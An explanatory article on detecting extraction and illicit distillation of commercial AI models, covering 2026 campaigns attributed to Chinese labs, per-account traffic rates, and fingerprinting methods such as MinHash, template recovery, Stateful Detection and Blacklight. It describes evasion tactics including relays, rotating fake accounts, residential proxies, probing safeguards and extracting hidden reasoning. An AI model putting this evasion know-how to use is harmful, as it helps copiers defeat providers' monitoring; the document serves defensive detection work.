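# Detecting model extraction from query patterns, input fingerprints and linked accounts

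## What is an extraction campaign, and what can a provider see of it?

Model extraction is the copying of a machine-learning model's abilities using its answers. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their AI models through an API (application programming interface). A customer's program sends a query over the internet and receives the model's answer. The model itself, a very large set of numbers called parameters, stays on the provider's servers, but a customer who collects enough answers can train a second model to answer in much the same way.

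An extraction campaign is a sustained, organised effort to collect a model's answers in order to copy the model. Researchers were copying commercial models in experiments by 2016. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI has called public attention to such campaigns since early 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories of drawing over 16 million exchanges from its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Providers try to recognise such campaigns in their traffic. Their success depends on what a customer must send to copy a model and how much of that the provider records.

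### From answers to a copy

The copier chooses a set of queries, sends them, stores each one with its answer, and trains a new model on the stored pairs. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls the original the target model, the copy the substitute model, and the number of queries available the query budget. The copier often repeats these steps, because early answers show which further queries would be most informative.

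Learning theorists had long studied how to reconstruct a function by querying its values. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) studied this question for the models that cloud services were then selling. Many of these were classifiers, which sort an input into one of a few classes. A logistic regression, for instance, takes *d* numbers describing a case, forms the weighted sum w·x + β, and returns the probability p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + β)). This rearranges to ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + β. Each answer therefore gives the copier one linear equation in *d* + 1 unknowns (the *d* weights and the constant β), so *d* + 1 random queries, or 21 for a model with 20 inputs, are almost always enough to find them all.

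Tramèr and colleagues attacked models they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon and BigML. They needed between 650 and 4,013 queries to make copies that matched the original on every tested input. At BigML's prices of the time, the largest of these attacks would have cost between 40 cents and $20. The obvious remedy, returning only the class and withholding the probability, raised the number of queries by up to a hundredfold but did not prevent copying.

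Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Knockoff Nets*, tried the equation-solving approach on complex image models and found it did no better than chance. They then set out to copy a model's function instead of its parameters, by sending arbitrary images to an image classifier and training a "knockoff" on its outputs. The images did not have to resemble the original's training data, and the knockoff could have a different internal design. They made a reasonable copy of an image-analysis API for as little as $30.

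Someone copying a language model usually wants particular skills. Exact agreement is not the goal, because the model answers in open text. The copier sends the model tasks, such as programming problems or tables to analyse, and trains another model to imitate the answers. The copier can also have the model grade other answers against a list of criteria and use the grades as a training signal, as Anthropic observed in one of the campaigns it reported.

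Other campaigns target the model's reasoning trace, the step-by-step working it writes before its final answer. Anthropic argues that training on these traces improves the copy on tasks well beyond those in the collected exchanges. Claude now returns a summary of its reasoning, which makes stolen transcripts less useful for training. Attackers who want the full trace have to ask for it, so their queries contain a request that a plain programming problem does not.

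### The same technique, with and without permission

Distillation is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It is a standard and lawful method when the teacher's owner agrees. AI laboratories routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones for their customers.

This differs little from extraction technically. Orekondy and colleagues treat distillation as a special case of their set-up in which the copier already knows the task, the training data and the teacher's internals. The experiments in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) also suggest that the two are similar. A copier who has inputs but no correct labels uses the target as a labelling service and gets little from the attack beyond the labels.

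The difference between the two is permission. Anthropic reserves the term "illicit distillation" for covert, industrial-scale campaigns without authorisation, typically run through fake accounts. But permission depends on contracts and identities, which a provider can't determine from a query. A retailer that has a model label a million product reviews, or a university group that runs a large benchmark, may produce traffic as heavy and repetitive as a campaign's. Query monitoring can pick out traffic that would make good training data for a student model, but the provider has to establish by other means whether the customer is entitled to use it that way.

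### What the logs hold

A provider that sells directly to its customers can record the text of each query and answer, the length of the answer, the time of the request, the account that sent it, the payment method, and some network and device data. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. These logs may contain prompts, responses, and the outputs of automatic classifiers run on them. OpenAI puts account details, billing information and usage statistics in a separate category called system data.

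An older version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* shows how detailed identity data can be, though it covers consumer products and not business customers of the API. It lists name, email address, phone number, payment information, device type, operating system, browser, internet provider, time zone, IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) and the dates and times of access. A provider will learn less about a device from a company's server request than from a browser visit. Even so, Anthropic traced the campaigns it reported in February 2026 partly through IP addresses and request metadata, and in one of them it also found shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

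A provider is more likely to be missing the text of prompts and responses than the rest of the record. If it deletes text after thirty days, an investigator who becomes suspicious in the third month of a campaign will find the first month's queries gone, unless the provider had grounds to keep them longer or kept a condensed record of them. Some customers' text never enters the logs. OpenAI offers Zero Data Retention to customers who apply and are approved. This keeps their prompts and responses out of the abuse-monitoring logs, but account, billing and usage data remain. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw it for particular models in response to severe risks.

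The gaps are larger when customers reach a model through a cloud platform. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, says that the companies supplying models on Amazon Bedrock have no access to the logs or to customers' prompts and completions. For some models, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, AWS's *Data retention* page says that AWS does not keep the text either. For the newer Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* page says that AWS generally stores all traffic for up to 30 days, runs automated checks on it and may have its own staff review what the checks flag. Anthropic does not receive this traffic. The rules have changed quickly. In June 2026, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) described a compulsory setting that sent the text to Anthropic. AWS now lists that setting as a legacy option under which it shares nothing.

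Microsoft likewise withholds prompts and completions on its Azure cloud from OpenAI. But Anthropic processes the prompts and outputs for Claude on Microsoft's Foundry platform, even when Azure hosts the model (InfoQ, 2026). Microsoft manages identity and billing there, according to Meyer (2026), a user of Microsoft's help forum who cited the company's documentation. So a model's developer may have only the billing records, only the text, or neither, depending on which platform the customer used. When a campaign uses several platforms at once, the evidence of it is split between companies.

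Resellers hide their users' identities from the provider. They run relays, which are services that forward real users' requests to another company's model. The provider receives the full text, but the account, the card and the IP address belong to the relay. Anthropic described one such network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Some relays also store the exchanges and sell them to AI laboratories as training data. Ordinary people asked those questions for their own reasons, so the provider has no extraction queries to find and can only look for the relay.

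### Why one query looks harmless, and five levels at which to look

Extraction queries to a language model can look like ordinary use, because a copier who wants skills that are useful to real users will ask for what real users ask for. The 2016 attacks, by contrast, used vectors of random numbers that no real customer would send. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) point out in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* that published extraction methods draw their queries from Wikipedia-like text, reading-comprehension exercises and medical questions. Anthropic gives an example, close to prompts it saw in real campaigns, that tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete and transparent reasoning. Any consultancy might write such a prompt, but Anthropic recognised it as part of a campaign because variations of it arrived tens of thousands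 of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all directed at the same narrow ability.

Most of the evidence is therefore in how queries relate to one another, and which relations a provider can see depends on how much traffic it examines together.

| Level | What the provider examines | An example that no lower level shows |
|---|---|---|
| Query | One request and its answer | An instruction to write out all reasoning in a fixed format |
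| Session | One connected run of queries from one account | Each query builds on the last answer, closing in on the point where the model's answer changes |
| Account | All of one customer's sessions over days or weeks | The same template, with a new subject filled in, opens thousands of separate sessions |
| Group of accounts | Accounts that seem to have one operator | Accounts with modest traffic share a payment card and start and stop together |
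| Whole population | All traffic, compared with the service's past | One kind of task takes up far more of the traffic than usual, spread over accounts with no visible connection |

The query level is the lowest level. Single queries usually look innocent, but requests for reasoning traces can be distinctive enough for a classifier to catch individually, and Anthropic has built detectors for them.

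Looking for campaigns at a higher level also has drawbacks. Liu and colleagues test queries in batches, or traffic windows, which may come from one account, several accounts or the whole service. A campaign may supply every query in a window drawn from a single dishonest account, but only one in twenty in a window drawn from the whole service, where the other traffic obscures it. Traffic at the population level also includes benign coordination, the similarity that arises when many honest users do the same thing at once, for example because a popular application has sent all its customers a new prompt template. The levels also need different records. The group-level example in the table uses payment and timing data, which a developer may lack for cloud customers, while the account-level example can't be used where the text is missing.

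### Embeddings and error rates

To compare queries by meaning, a program must first convert each one into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose "How do I sort a list in Python?" becomes (0.9, 0.1), "Put this Python array in order" becomes (0.8, 0.2) and "When should I plant tomatoes?" becomes (0.1, 0.9). The distance between the two programming questions is about 0.14, even though they share few words, while the distance from the first of them to the gardening question is about 1.13. An embedding reflects a query's subject and phrasing but not its purpose, so a campaign's question about sorting lists will be very close to a student's.

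A detector's detection rate is the share of real campaigns, or of windows containing one, that it flags. Its false-alarm rate is the share of benign accounts or windows that it flags. Research papers usually call these the true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR). If a provider tests 1,020 windows, 20 of which contain campaign queries, and the detector flags 18 of those 20 and 10 of the other 1,000, its detection rate is 90% and its false-alarm rate is 1%. But 10 of its 28 alarms are false, and that proportion rises as campaigns become rarer.

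## What did the campaigns reported in 2026 look like in API traffic?

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and three US government agencies accused Chinese AI companies of running extraction campaigns, and Google reported a campaign against its Gemini models. The campaigns produced very different API traffic. Some sent hundreds of queries a day from each account, all built on the same template. One sent about two prompts a day from each of several thousand accounts, which had little in common except the wording of their prompts. Others forwarded real customers' questions, which followed no template.

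### High volume with a repeated prompt

In February, Anthropic reported three campaigns that made 16 million exchanges (an exchange is one query and its answer) through about 24,000 accounts it called fraudulent. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic gave no dates, so outsiders can't work out a daily rate, but the totals come to about 690 exchanges per account. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, so they must have averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each.

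In all three campaigns, the prompts concentrated on a few valuable skills, such as coding, operating other software and reasoning through long tasks. Anthropic found their volume, structure and focus unlike normal use. DeepSeek's campaign used accounts with shared payment methods, coordinated timing and identical patterns of requests. Anthropic took this as a sign of load balancing, in which a program spreads work across many accounts to increase throughput and avoid attention. This makes each account less conspicuous, but it also gives the accounts similar timing, which a provider can notice by comparing them. Moonshot mixed several types of account and routes to Claude, which made its campaign harder to recognise as one operation.

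Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Such a switch would be weak evidence against a single account, because many honest developers try a new model on the day it comes out. It is stronger evidence when a group of accounts already under suspicion switches together.

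In September, Anthropic reported a much larger campaign and attributed it to Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and technology company that develops the Qwen models. Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. Alibaba's software added the same prompt, aimed at Claude's reasoning, to each request. At its peak, the campaign produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account, which is one every 100 seconds around the clock. Over the full 92 days, the average was about 1.6 million exchanges a day, or 470 per account if 3,500 accounts were in use throughout.

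Neither the volume nor the fixed prompt would incriminate one of these accounts. A company that builds a customer-service assistant on Claude also sends the same instructions with every request, and a popular assistant handles far more than 860 conversations a day. Alibaba's prompt was unusual because it asked for reasoning and because thousands of supposedly unrelated customers were using it. A provider can see the request for reasoning in a single query, but has to compare accounts to find the shared wording.

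Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from private homes. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly switched to another. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and from Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker. Accounts linked by shared infrastructure may therefore belong to a reseller with several clients, and an investigator still has to work out which client sent which queries.

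An earlier count of Alibaba's traffic is hard to reconcile with these figures. AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a 10 June letter in which Anthropic told two US senators about more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 a day per account. Anthropic did not explain the difference between the two counts in September. If both counts are complete, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges came after 5 June, at about 2.2 million a day, and the daily rate more than tripled after Anthropic had found the campaign. Alternatively, Anthropic may have rechecked its logs and attributed older traffic to Alibaba that it had missed in June.

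Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai outside China, used far fewer accounts. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges over ten days in June in a pipeline that rotated through 273 accounts, or about 280 exchanges per account per day. Zhipu had captured reasoning from Claude and was sending it back to Claude to be cleaned up for training. Its queries therefore contained text that Claude had written. A provider that keeps a record of its model's answers could look for such text.

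Some campaigns also have a visible trial stage. Anthropic describes an unnamed laboratory that sent over 12,000 test requests, each trying a different way around Anthropic's protections. Most failed, and the laboratory then launched a larger campaign using the methods that had worked. A provider that notices such a burst of varied, mostly unsuccessful attempts has some warning before the bulk of the collection begins.

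### Low volume with a shared pattern

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, concerns attempts to extract protected reasoning, OpenAI's name for the reasoning traces that its models do not show to users. Individual accounts did very little. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, OpenAI first saw low-level activity on 1 July, which then grew gradually. On 24 and 25 July, it observed 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the same extraction pattern, an average of four each over the two days. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation, there were 15,000 suspicious users.

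Neither a reasonable volume limit nor a search for unusually heavy customers will catch an account that sends two such prompts a day. The evidence was in the wording of the prompts, and once OpenAI knew the pattern, it could search for it among all its users. The number of suspicious users nearly quadrupled within three days of the peak, but part of that increase may reflect a wider search.

A shared pattern is weaker evidence of a common operator than a shared payment card, because people copy tricks that work and can discover the same ones independently. Outside researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August, so more than one group knew of it. OpenAI said it was unclear whether all the activity was related, and attributed only a "core cluster" to people working on behalf of Moonshot. The figure of 15,000 users is therefore a count of accounts that matched the pattern, and may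 include more than one operation.

Google's case also involved attempts to obtain reasoning. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* summarises a February 2026 disclosure in which Google's Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini. At its peak, the campaign Anthropic attributed to Alibaba produced that many exchanges in about 50 minutes. A campaign as small as the one Google described would be a tiny share of a large provider's total traffic, so the provider would have to recognise it by what the prompts asked for. Without the number of accounts or the dates, it is impossible to tell how busy each account was.

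### Relayed real use

Anthropic also found that Moonshot had forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude while those customers believed Kimi was answering them. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through a reseller's network of 5,380 accounts, or about six requests per account per day. Most of the accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Moonshot showed Claude's answers to the customers and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic attributed over 23 million exchanges in total to Moonshot between May and July.

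The people who wrote these queries were doing real work, and one was an engineer building an internal system for a large state-owned company in China. Their requests were therefore as varied as those of Claude's own customers.

DeepSeek relayed requests more selectively. It tagged customers who were using its models through coding tools such as OpenCode or Anthropic's Claude Code, and sent some of their requests to Claude. Genuine Claude customers use the same tools, so these requests probably looked much like ordinary programming sessions. Anthropic attributed over 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, about 80 times the total it had reported for DeepSeek in February.

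According to Anthropic, Xiaomi saved its customers' conversations with its MiMo models and later replayed them to Claude. It sent over 400,000 requests through more than 1,500 accounts over 20 days in March and April, or about 13 per account per day. Most of this traffic began just as a free trial of a new MiMo model was ending. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered the trial partly to gather conversations for this purpose. The trial gave Anthropic a clue from outside its logs, as did MiniMax's public product plans, which Anthropic compared with that company's activity.

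SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, was one of the buyers of stored exchanges, which its data vendors had obtained from services that operate between users and Claude. MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company. The reseller offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from MiniMax or any other Chinese company, which Anthropic takes as evidence that the reseller exists to collect training data.

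Relayed traffic is therefore easiest to detect by looking at groups of accounts. Anthropic uses metadata and signs of irregular activity to identify accounts in a reseller's network, then tries to work out which organisation is behind the traffic. The content of a single account may help a little. Xiaomi's replayed conversations contained the personal details of hundreds of people in at least a dozen languages, which would be odd for an account that claims to belong to one programmer. But a legitimate translation service also sends text from many strangers in many languages, and six requests a day give an investigator little to compare.

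### Exchanges per account per day

The figures in the table show the average number of exchanges per account per day, *N*/(*A* × *T*), where *N* is the number of exchanges, *A* is the number of accounts and *T* is the number of days.

| Activity | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Per account per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, peak day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 | about 860 | Anthropic |
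| Alibaba, May to July | over 151 million | 3,500 (number at the peak) | 92 | about 470 | Anthropic |
| Zhipu, cleaning of captured reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | about 280 | Anthropic |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | 45 | about 26 | AsiaOne |
| Xiaomi, replayed conversations | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 | about 13 | Anthropic |
| Moonshot, relayed requests | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | about 6 | Anthropic |
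| OpenAI's two peak days | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 | about 2 | Johnson |

These averages hold only if every account was active for the whole period. Providers ban accounts and operators replace them, so the accounts in use on any one day may have been much busier. If an account lasts *L* days on average, its rate while active is *N*/(*A* × *L*). If each of Moonshot's accounts had lasted two of the ten days, it would have sent 28 requests a day instead of six. This could also explain much of the gap between the two Alibaba counts. The June figures come to about 1,150 exchanges per account, which an account sending 470 a day would reach in two and a half days. Anthropic has not published how long the accounts lasted.

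The rates matter because many common warning signs depend on heavy use. In September, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which advised providers to watch for accounts whose usage is out of proportion to their subscription, new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and traffic on the scale of a large business. These signs fit accounts like Alibaba's and Zhipu's, as well as another practice the agencies described, in which companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. An account that sends two or six requests a day would show none of these signs.

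Comparing activity across companies, as the agencies recommend, is more useful against thinly spread campaigns. The agencies reported that operators divide their requests among several model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators (services that offer many companies' models through one connection and hide details about the user). If one route stops working, the operators' software automatically switches to another. A provider that counts only its own traffic may therefore see a small part of a campaign and underestimate its size and coordination.

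### How strong is the public evidence?

A provider that finds 3,500 accounts using the same unusual prompt has good evidence that they are coordinated. It needs further evidence to show which company controls them, and much less of that evidence is public.

Anthropic expressed high confidence in its attributions. In February, it relied on IP addresses, request metadata (the technical details that accompany each query), signs in the technical infrastructure and, in some cases, sightings by other companies. The metadata for Moonshot's campaign matched the public profiles of senior staff, and the metadata for DeepSeek's led to particular researchers. This would be strong evidence if outsiders could examine it, but Anthropic has published only a description. Its September report listed web domains and a network address for an unrelated network of fake dating apps, so other investigators can check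 that case, but it listed nothing comparable for the distillation campaigns.

OpenAI disclosed even less. Johnson points out that it cited no technical evidence connecting the core cluster to Moonshot, and that it declined to provide more "for security reasons". Secrecy is practical because operators can use published indicators to work out what to change, but it also means the public has to take the attribution on trust.

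The accusers compete with the companies they accuse, whose models are often free or much cheaper. Anthropic also has a political interest. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used 24,000 fake accounts* describes the company as one of the most vocal supporters of limiting chip sales to China, and notes that it explicitly linked the February disclosure to that cause. These interests don't make the counts wrong, but nobody without access to the logs has been able to confirm them. Press coverage adds little confirmation. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), for example, attributes the figures to Anthropic and treats the accusations as allegations.

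Several accusers agree with one another. OpenAI told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek was using new methods to disguise its activity, according to TechInformed, and the three US agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun. The agencies went further than the providers. They called distillation the core of these companies' AI development and thought the Chinese government probably knew of it. They also said that DeepSeek collected data from US models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which weren't released until August and September 2025.

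Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked it about Anthropic's accusations in June. It had also not responded to the Chinese newspaper Global Times when the paper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). In that article, Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute on the AI industry, called the allegations an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and said that distillation is common throughout the industry. Anthropic does not dispute that distillation is common, but objects to the false accounts and the lack of permission. Tian also has a connection to one of the accused companies, since Anthropic named SenseTime three months later.

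In July, White House officials said Moonshot had built its Kimi K3 model by distilling US models, including Anthropic's Fable 5. The most specific reply came from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). He said sarcastically that Fable became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days.

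Xian's timeline makes it unlikely that Moonshot trained K3 from the beginning on Fable's answers, but they could have played a smaller role, because developers can train on collected answers at a late stage. Some customers may also have had Fable before July, since AsiaOne reported that Anthropic had disabled worldwide access to it in June, after the US Commerce Department restricted the model. But Anthropic's September report gives little support to the claim about Fable. It says that Moonshot sent the vast majority of the relayed requests to Opus, an older line of Claude models, and it discusses an attempt on Fable only in Zhipu's case. Xian's objection is a reasonable challenge to what officials said about K3, but it doesn't address whether Moonshot relayed requests to Opus.

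Other critics Shen cites called the government's accusations "political" and "reckless". They pointed to the lack of evidence and argued that a model's output is not under copyright, so copying it is not theft of intellectual property. This legal argument does not depend on whether the counts in the providers' reports are correct.

A mistaken attribution would matter less to someone designing a detector than to the accused company, because thousands of accounts with the same fixed prompt would be just as suspicious if an independent reseller ran them. A more serious limitation is that providers can report only the campaigns they noticed. Fixed prompts, shared payment cards and synchronised timing may be prominent in the published cases because they are the easiest signs to find, so the reports cannot show how common these signs are among undetected campaigns.

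## How are inputs, sessions and accounts fingerprinted?

A provider computes a short code, called an input fingerprint, from each query and looks for earlier queries with matching codes. This lets it find a prompt that thousands of accounts share without comparing each query with all the others, which it can't do when it receives millions a day. A match can mean identical text, similar wording, a common template or a similar meaning, depending on how the provider computes the code. The provider compares sessions and accounts using timing, payment and network data.

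### Identical queries

A hash function turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length. The same text always gives the same number, and changing one letter gives an unrelated number. A program can therefore find identical queries by looking up their hashes in a table, which takes about the same time no matter how many queries the table holds.

The program first normalises the text so that trivial differences don't change the hash. It converts everything to lower case, removes extra spaces and may replace every number with a placeholder. In that case, "Solve 12 + 7" and "solve 15 + 9" both become "solve # + #" and get the same hash. Stronger normalisation finds more matches, but it also gives the same hash to queries that are barely related.

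Exact hashing catches repeated queries and fixed instructions that a customer's program sends in a separate field. A provider can also hash the questions in well-known public datasets in advance and check whether an account is working through one of them. Exact hashing misses anything reworded, and many matches are innocent because thousands of people type "hello" or press the same button in an app.

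With many APIs, the customer's program resends the whole conversation with each follow-up question. This helps a provider reconstruct sessions, because a request that begins with an earlier request and its answer probably continues the same conversation. A provider might also search incoming queries for its own model's answers, for example after a case like Zhipu's. Because those answers normally come back as part of the conversation that produced them, the provider should look more closely at any that arrive inside a new question from another account.

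### Similar wording

To find queries that differ by a few words, a program cuts each text into overlapping fragments, often called shingles. With fragments of three words, "List three causes of inflation in Brazil" gives five fragments, from "list three causes" to "inflation in Brazil". The same question about Turkey also gives five, and only the last one differs. The two queries have four fragments in common out of six distinct ones. This proportion is their Jaccard similarity:

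J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| = 4/6 ≈ 0.67

MinHash, which Andrei Broder devised in the 1990s to find duplicate web pages, estimates this similarity from a short fingerprint of each text. It hashes every fragment of a text and keeps only the smallest hash. If we pool the fragments of two texts, each distinct fragment is equally likely to have the smallest hash. The two texts have the same minimum only if that fragment occurs in both, which happens with probability J. MinHash repeats this with, say, 100 different hash functions, and the share of the 100 minima that agree estimates J with a standard error of at most 0.05.

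Comparing 100 numbers for every pair of queries would still take too long. Locality-sensitive hashing avoids most of these comparisons. The program divides the 100 minima into 20 bands of 5 rows and compares two texts in full only if all five values agree in at least one band. For two texts of similarity *s*, all five values in a given band agree with probability *s*⁵. The probability that this happens in at least one of the 20 bands, and that the program therefore compares the texts, is 1 − (1 − *s*⁵)²⁰.

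| Similarity *s* | Chance of a full comparison |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 0.67 (the inflation questions) | 0.94 |
| 0.8 | 0.9996 |

The program almost never misses a close copy and skips most pairs that have little in common. Adding bands would catch more of the moderately similar pairs but require more comparisons, while adding rows to each band would do the opposite.

SimHash, a method by Moses Charikar, makes a smaller fingerprint. It hashes each fragment of a text to 64 bits and keeps a total for each bit position, adding 1 when a fragment's hash has a 1 there and subtracting 1 when it has a 0. The fingerprint has a 1 wherever the total is positive. If the fragment counts of two texts are vectors at an angle θ, the expected share of fingerprint bits that differ is θ/π. The fingerprint takes only eight bytes, but in a short text one changed word can flip many of the bits.

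Both methods catch copied text with light edits. They miss a paraphrase, which shares few fragments with the original. They also miss a fixed instruction when a long document accompanies it. If a 60-word instruction precedes a different 600-word article in each query, two queries share 58 of 1,258 three-word fragments, a similarity of 0.046. The program in the example would almost never compare them.

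### Templates

Template recovery separates the fixed part of a prompt from the parts that change, called slots. A program searches for fragments that recur in many queries, lines up the queries that contain them, and marks the words that stay the same as the template. Take these two queries:

- You are an expert chemist. Explain how catalysts work and show every step.
- You are an expert lawyer. Explain how contracts end and show every step.

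The template is "You are an expert [slot]. Explain how [slot] and show every step." The program can hash the template alone and count how many accounts use it, even if no two full queries match. This is a natural way to find prompts like the data-analyst instruction that Anthropic saw in tens of thousands of variations.

If the contents of the slots follow the order of a list, such as the chapters of a textbook, a program is probably generating the queries. But a retailer that classifies its products also sends one template filled in thousands of different ways, so the investigator has to consider what the template is used to request and how many supposedly unrelated accounts use it.

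Template recovery fails when a language model rewrites every prompt from scratch, because no fixed wording remains. The provider can then compare queries by meaning. It converts each query into an embedding and uses an index to find the nearest earlier ones without measuring every distance. This nearest-neighbour search can match "Show your full working" with "Explain each step of your reasoning", even though they share only the word "your".

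Embedding every query requires running a neural network, which takes far more computation than hashing. Many small embedding models also process only the first few hundred words, so the embedding can leave out an instruction at the end of a long document. The method also matches many queries from honest users, such as 200 students with the same homework. And if an extraction campaign covers a wide range of tasks, its queries may be no closer to each other than those of ordinary customers.

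### Stateful detection and Blacklight

Two systems for protecting image classifiers match fingerprints continuously as queries arrive. Their designers wanted to stop adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that a person barely notices but that make the classifier give the wrong label. An attacker who can't see inside the classifier finds these changes by trial and error, sending an image, reading the result and changing some pixels before trying again, often thousands of times.

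Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed that the provider keep a history of each account's queries instead of judging every image alone. Their detector uses a neural network to turn each image into an embedding of 256 numbers. They trained it on pairs of images by minimising

‖e₁ − e₂‖² + max(0, m² − ‖e₃ − e₄‖²)

where e₁ and e₂ are the embeddings of an image and a slightly rotated, brightened or otherwise altered copy, and e₃ and e₄ are those of two different images. The first term pulls copies together. The second pushes different images apart until the distance between them reaches m.

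For each new query, the detector finds the 50 nearest images in the account's history and averages their distances from the query. It raises an alarm if the average is below a threshold, which Chen and colleagues set so that 0.1% of ordinary training images would cause an alarm.

In tests on a classifier of small colour photographs, two attacks always succeeded eventually. One needed 325,200 queries on average and caused 6,377 alarms, while the other needed 14,720 queries and caused 288. Both caused one alarm every 51 queries. The detector needs 50 earlier queries for its average and clears the account's history after each alarm, so it could hardly have raised alarms more often. If the provider closes the account at every alarm, the attacker needs hundreds or thousands of accounts to produce one altered image. One of the attacks still caused at least 100 alarms on average when the attacker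 disguised each query, for example by rotating the image or changing its brightness.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) replaces the neural network with hashes. It first rounds the pixel values to remove tiny changes, then arranges them in one long row. A 32 × 32 colour image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. A window 20 values wide moves along the row one value at a time, and Blacklight hashes the contents at each of the 3,053 positions. It sorts the hashes by size and keeps 50 from one end of the list as the fingerprint. If more than 25 of them match the fingerprint of an earlier query, Blacklight rejects the new query.

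This is close to MinHash, since both methods use the order of the hashes to choose a consistent sample of fragments. Changing one pixel value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 hashes, so on average it replaces about a third of one hash in the fingerprint. Blacklight also adds a secret salt value before hashing, so an attacker can't predict which hashes will form the fingerprint. An attacker who knows every other setting can still work out which pixels to change to alter the most hashes. When Li and colleagues tried this with two attacks, the changes grew too large for an adversarial example within 533 queries.

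Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four image classifiers, with a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. Blacklight detected every attack before the attack succeeded. It detected four of them within seven queries on average and flagged over 95% of the attacker's queries. The fifth attack starts from a very different image and changes it gradually. Blacklight needed 19 to 48 queries to detect this attack and flagged between 62% and 95% of the attacker's queries.

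When Blacklight rejected the queries it recognised, no attacker succeeded within 100,000 queries. Attackers succeeded in 78% to 100% of cases against Chen and colleagues' detector, which recognised fewer than 2% of their queries. Most of this difference comes from what happens after an alarm. A detector that raises one alarm every 52 queries and then clears its history can flag only about 2% of queries. Chen and colleagues expected the provider to close the account, whereas Li and colleagues, who designed Blacklight, assumed the attacker would continue from another account. Blacklight compares each query with those of all accounts, so switching accounts doesn't help the attacker.

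Hashing makes it practical to compare a new input with many earlier ones. Li and colleagues took 23 minutes to compare one larger image with a million others pixel by pixel, while Blacklight searched 100,000 stored fingerprints in a few milliseconds. They suggested deleting the fingerprints every day or two to save space. If the fingerprints were deleted daily, an attacker who stopped after each rejection and waited for the next deletion would have needed about three years to complete the fastest attack.

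Both systems rely on a constraint that does not apply to model extraction. An adversarial example must stay within a small distance of the original image, so the attacker has to send many images from the same small region. Someone copying a model wants answers from across a whole field, and a near-copy of an earlier question adds little to the student model's training. Li and colleagues explicitly excluded attackers who use their queries to train a copy of the model, and left text to future work.

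Some extraction campaigns send near-copies of the same query. A copier may repeat a question to collect several answers, or send a classifier slightly different inputs to find where its answer changes. A fixed prompt also makes queries similar. But Blacklight requires half the fingerprint to match, so it would miss the 60-word instruction in the earlier example, which accounts for only 9% of each query's fragments.

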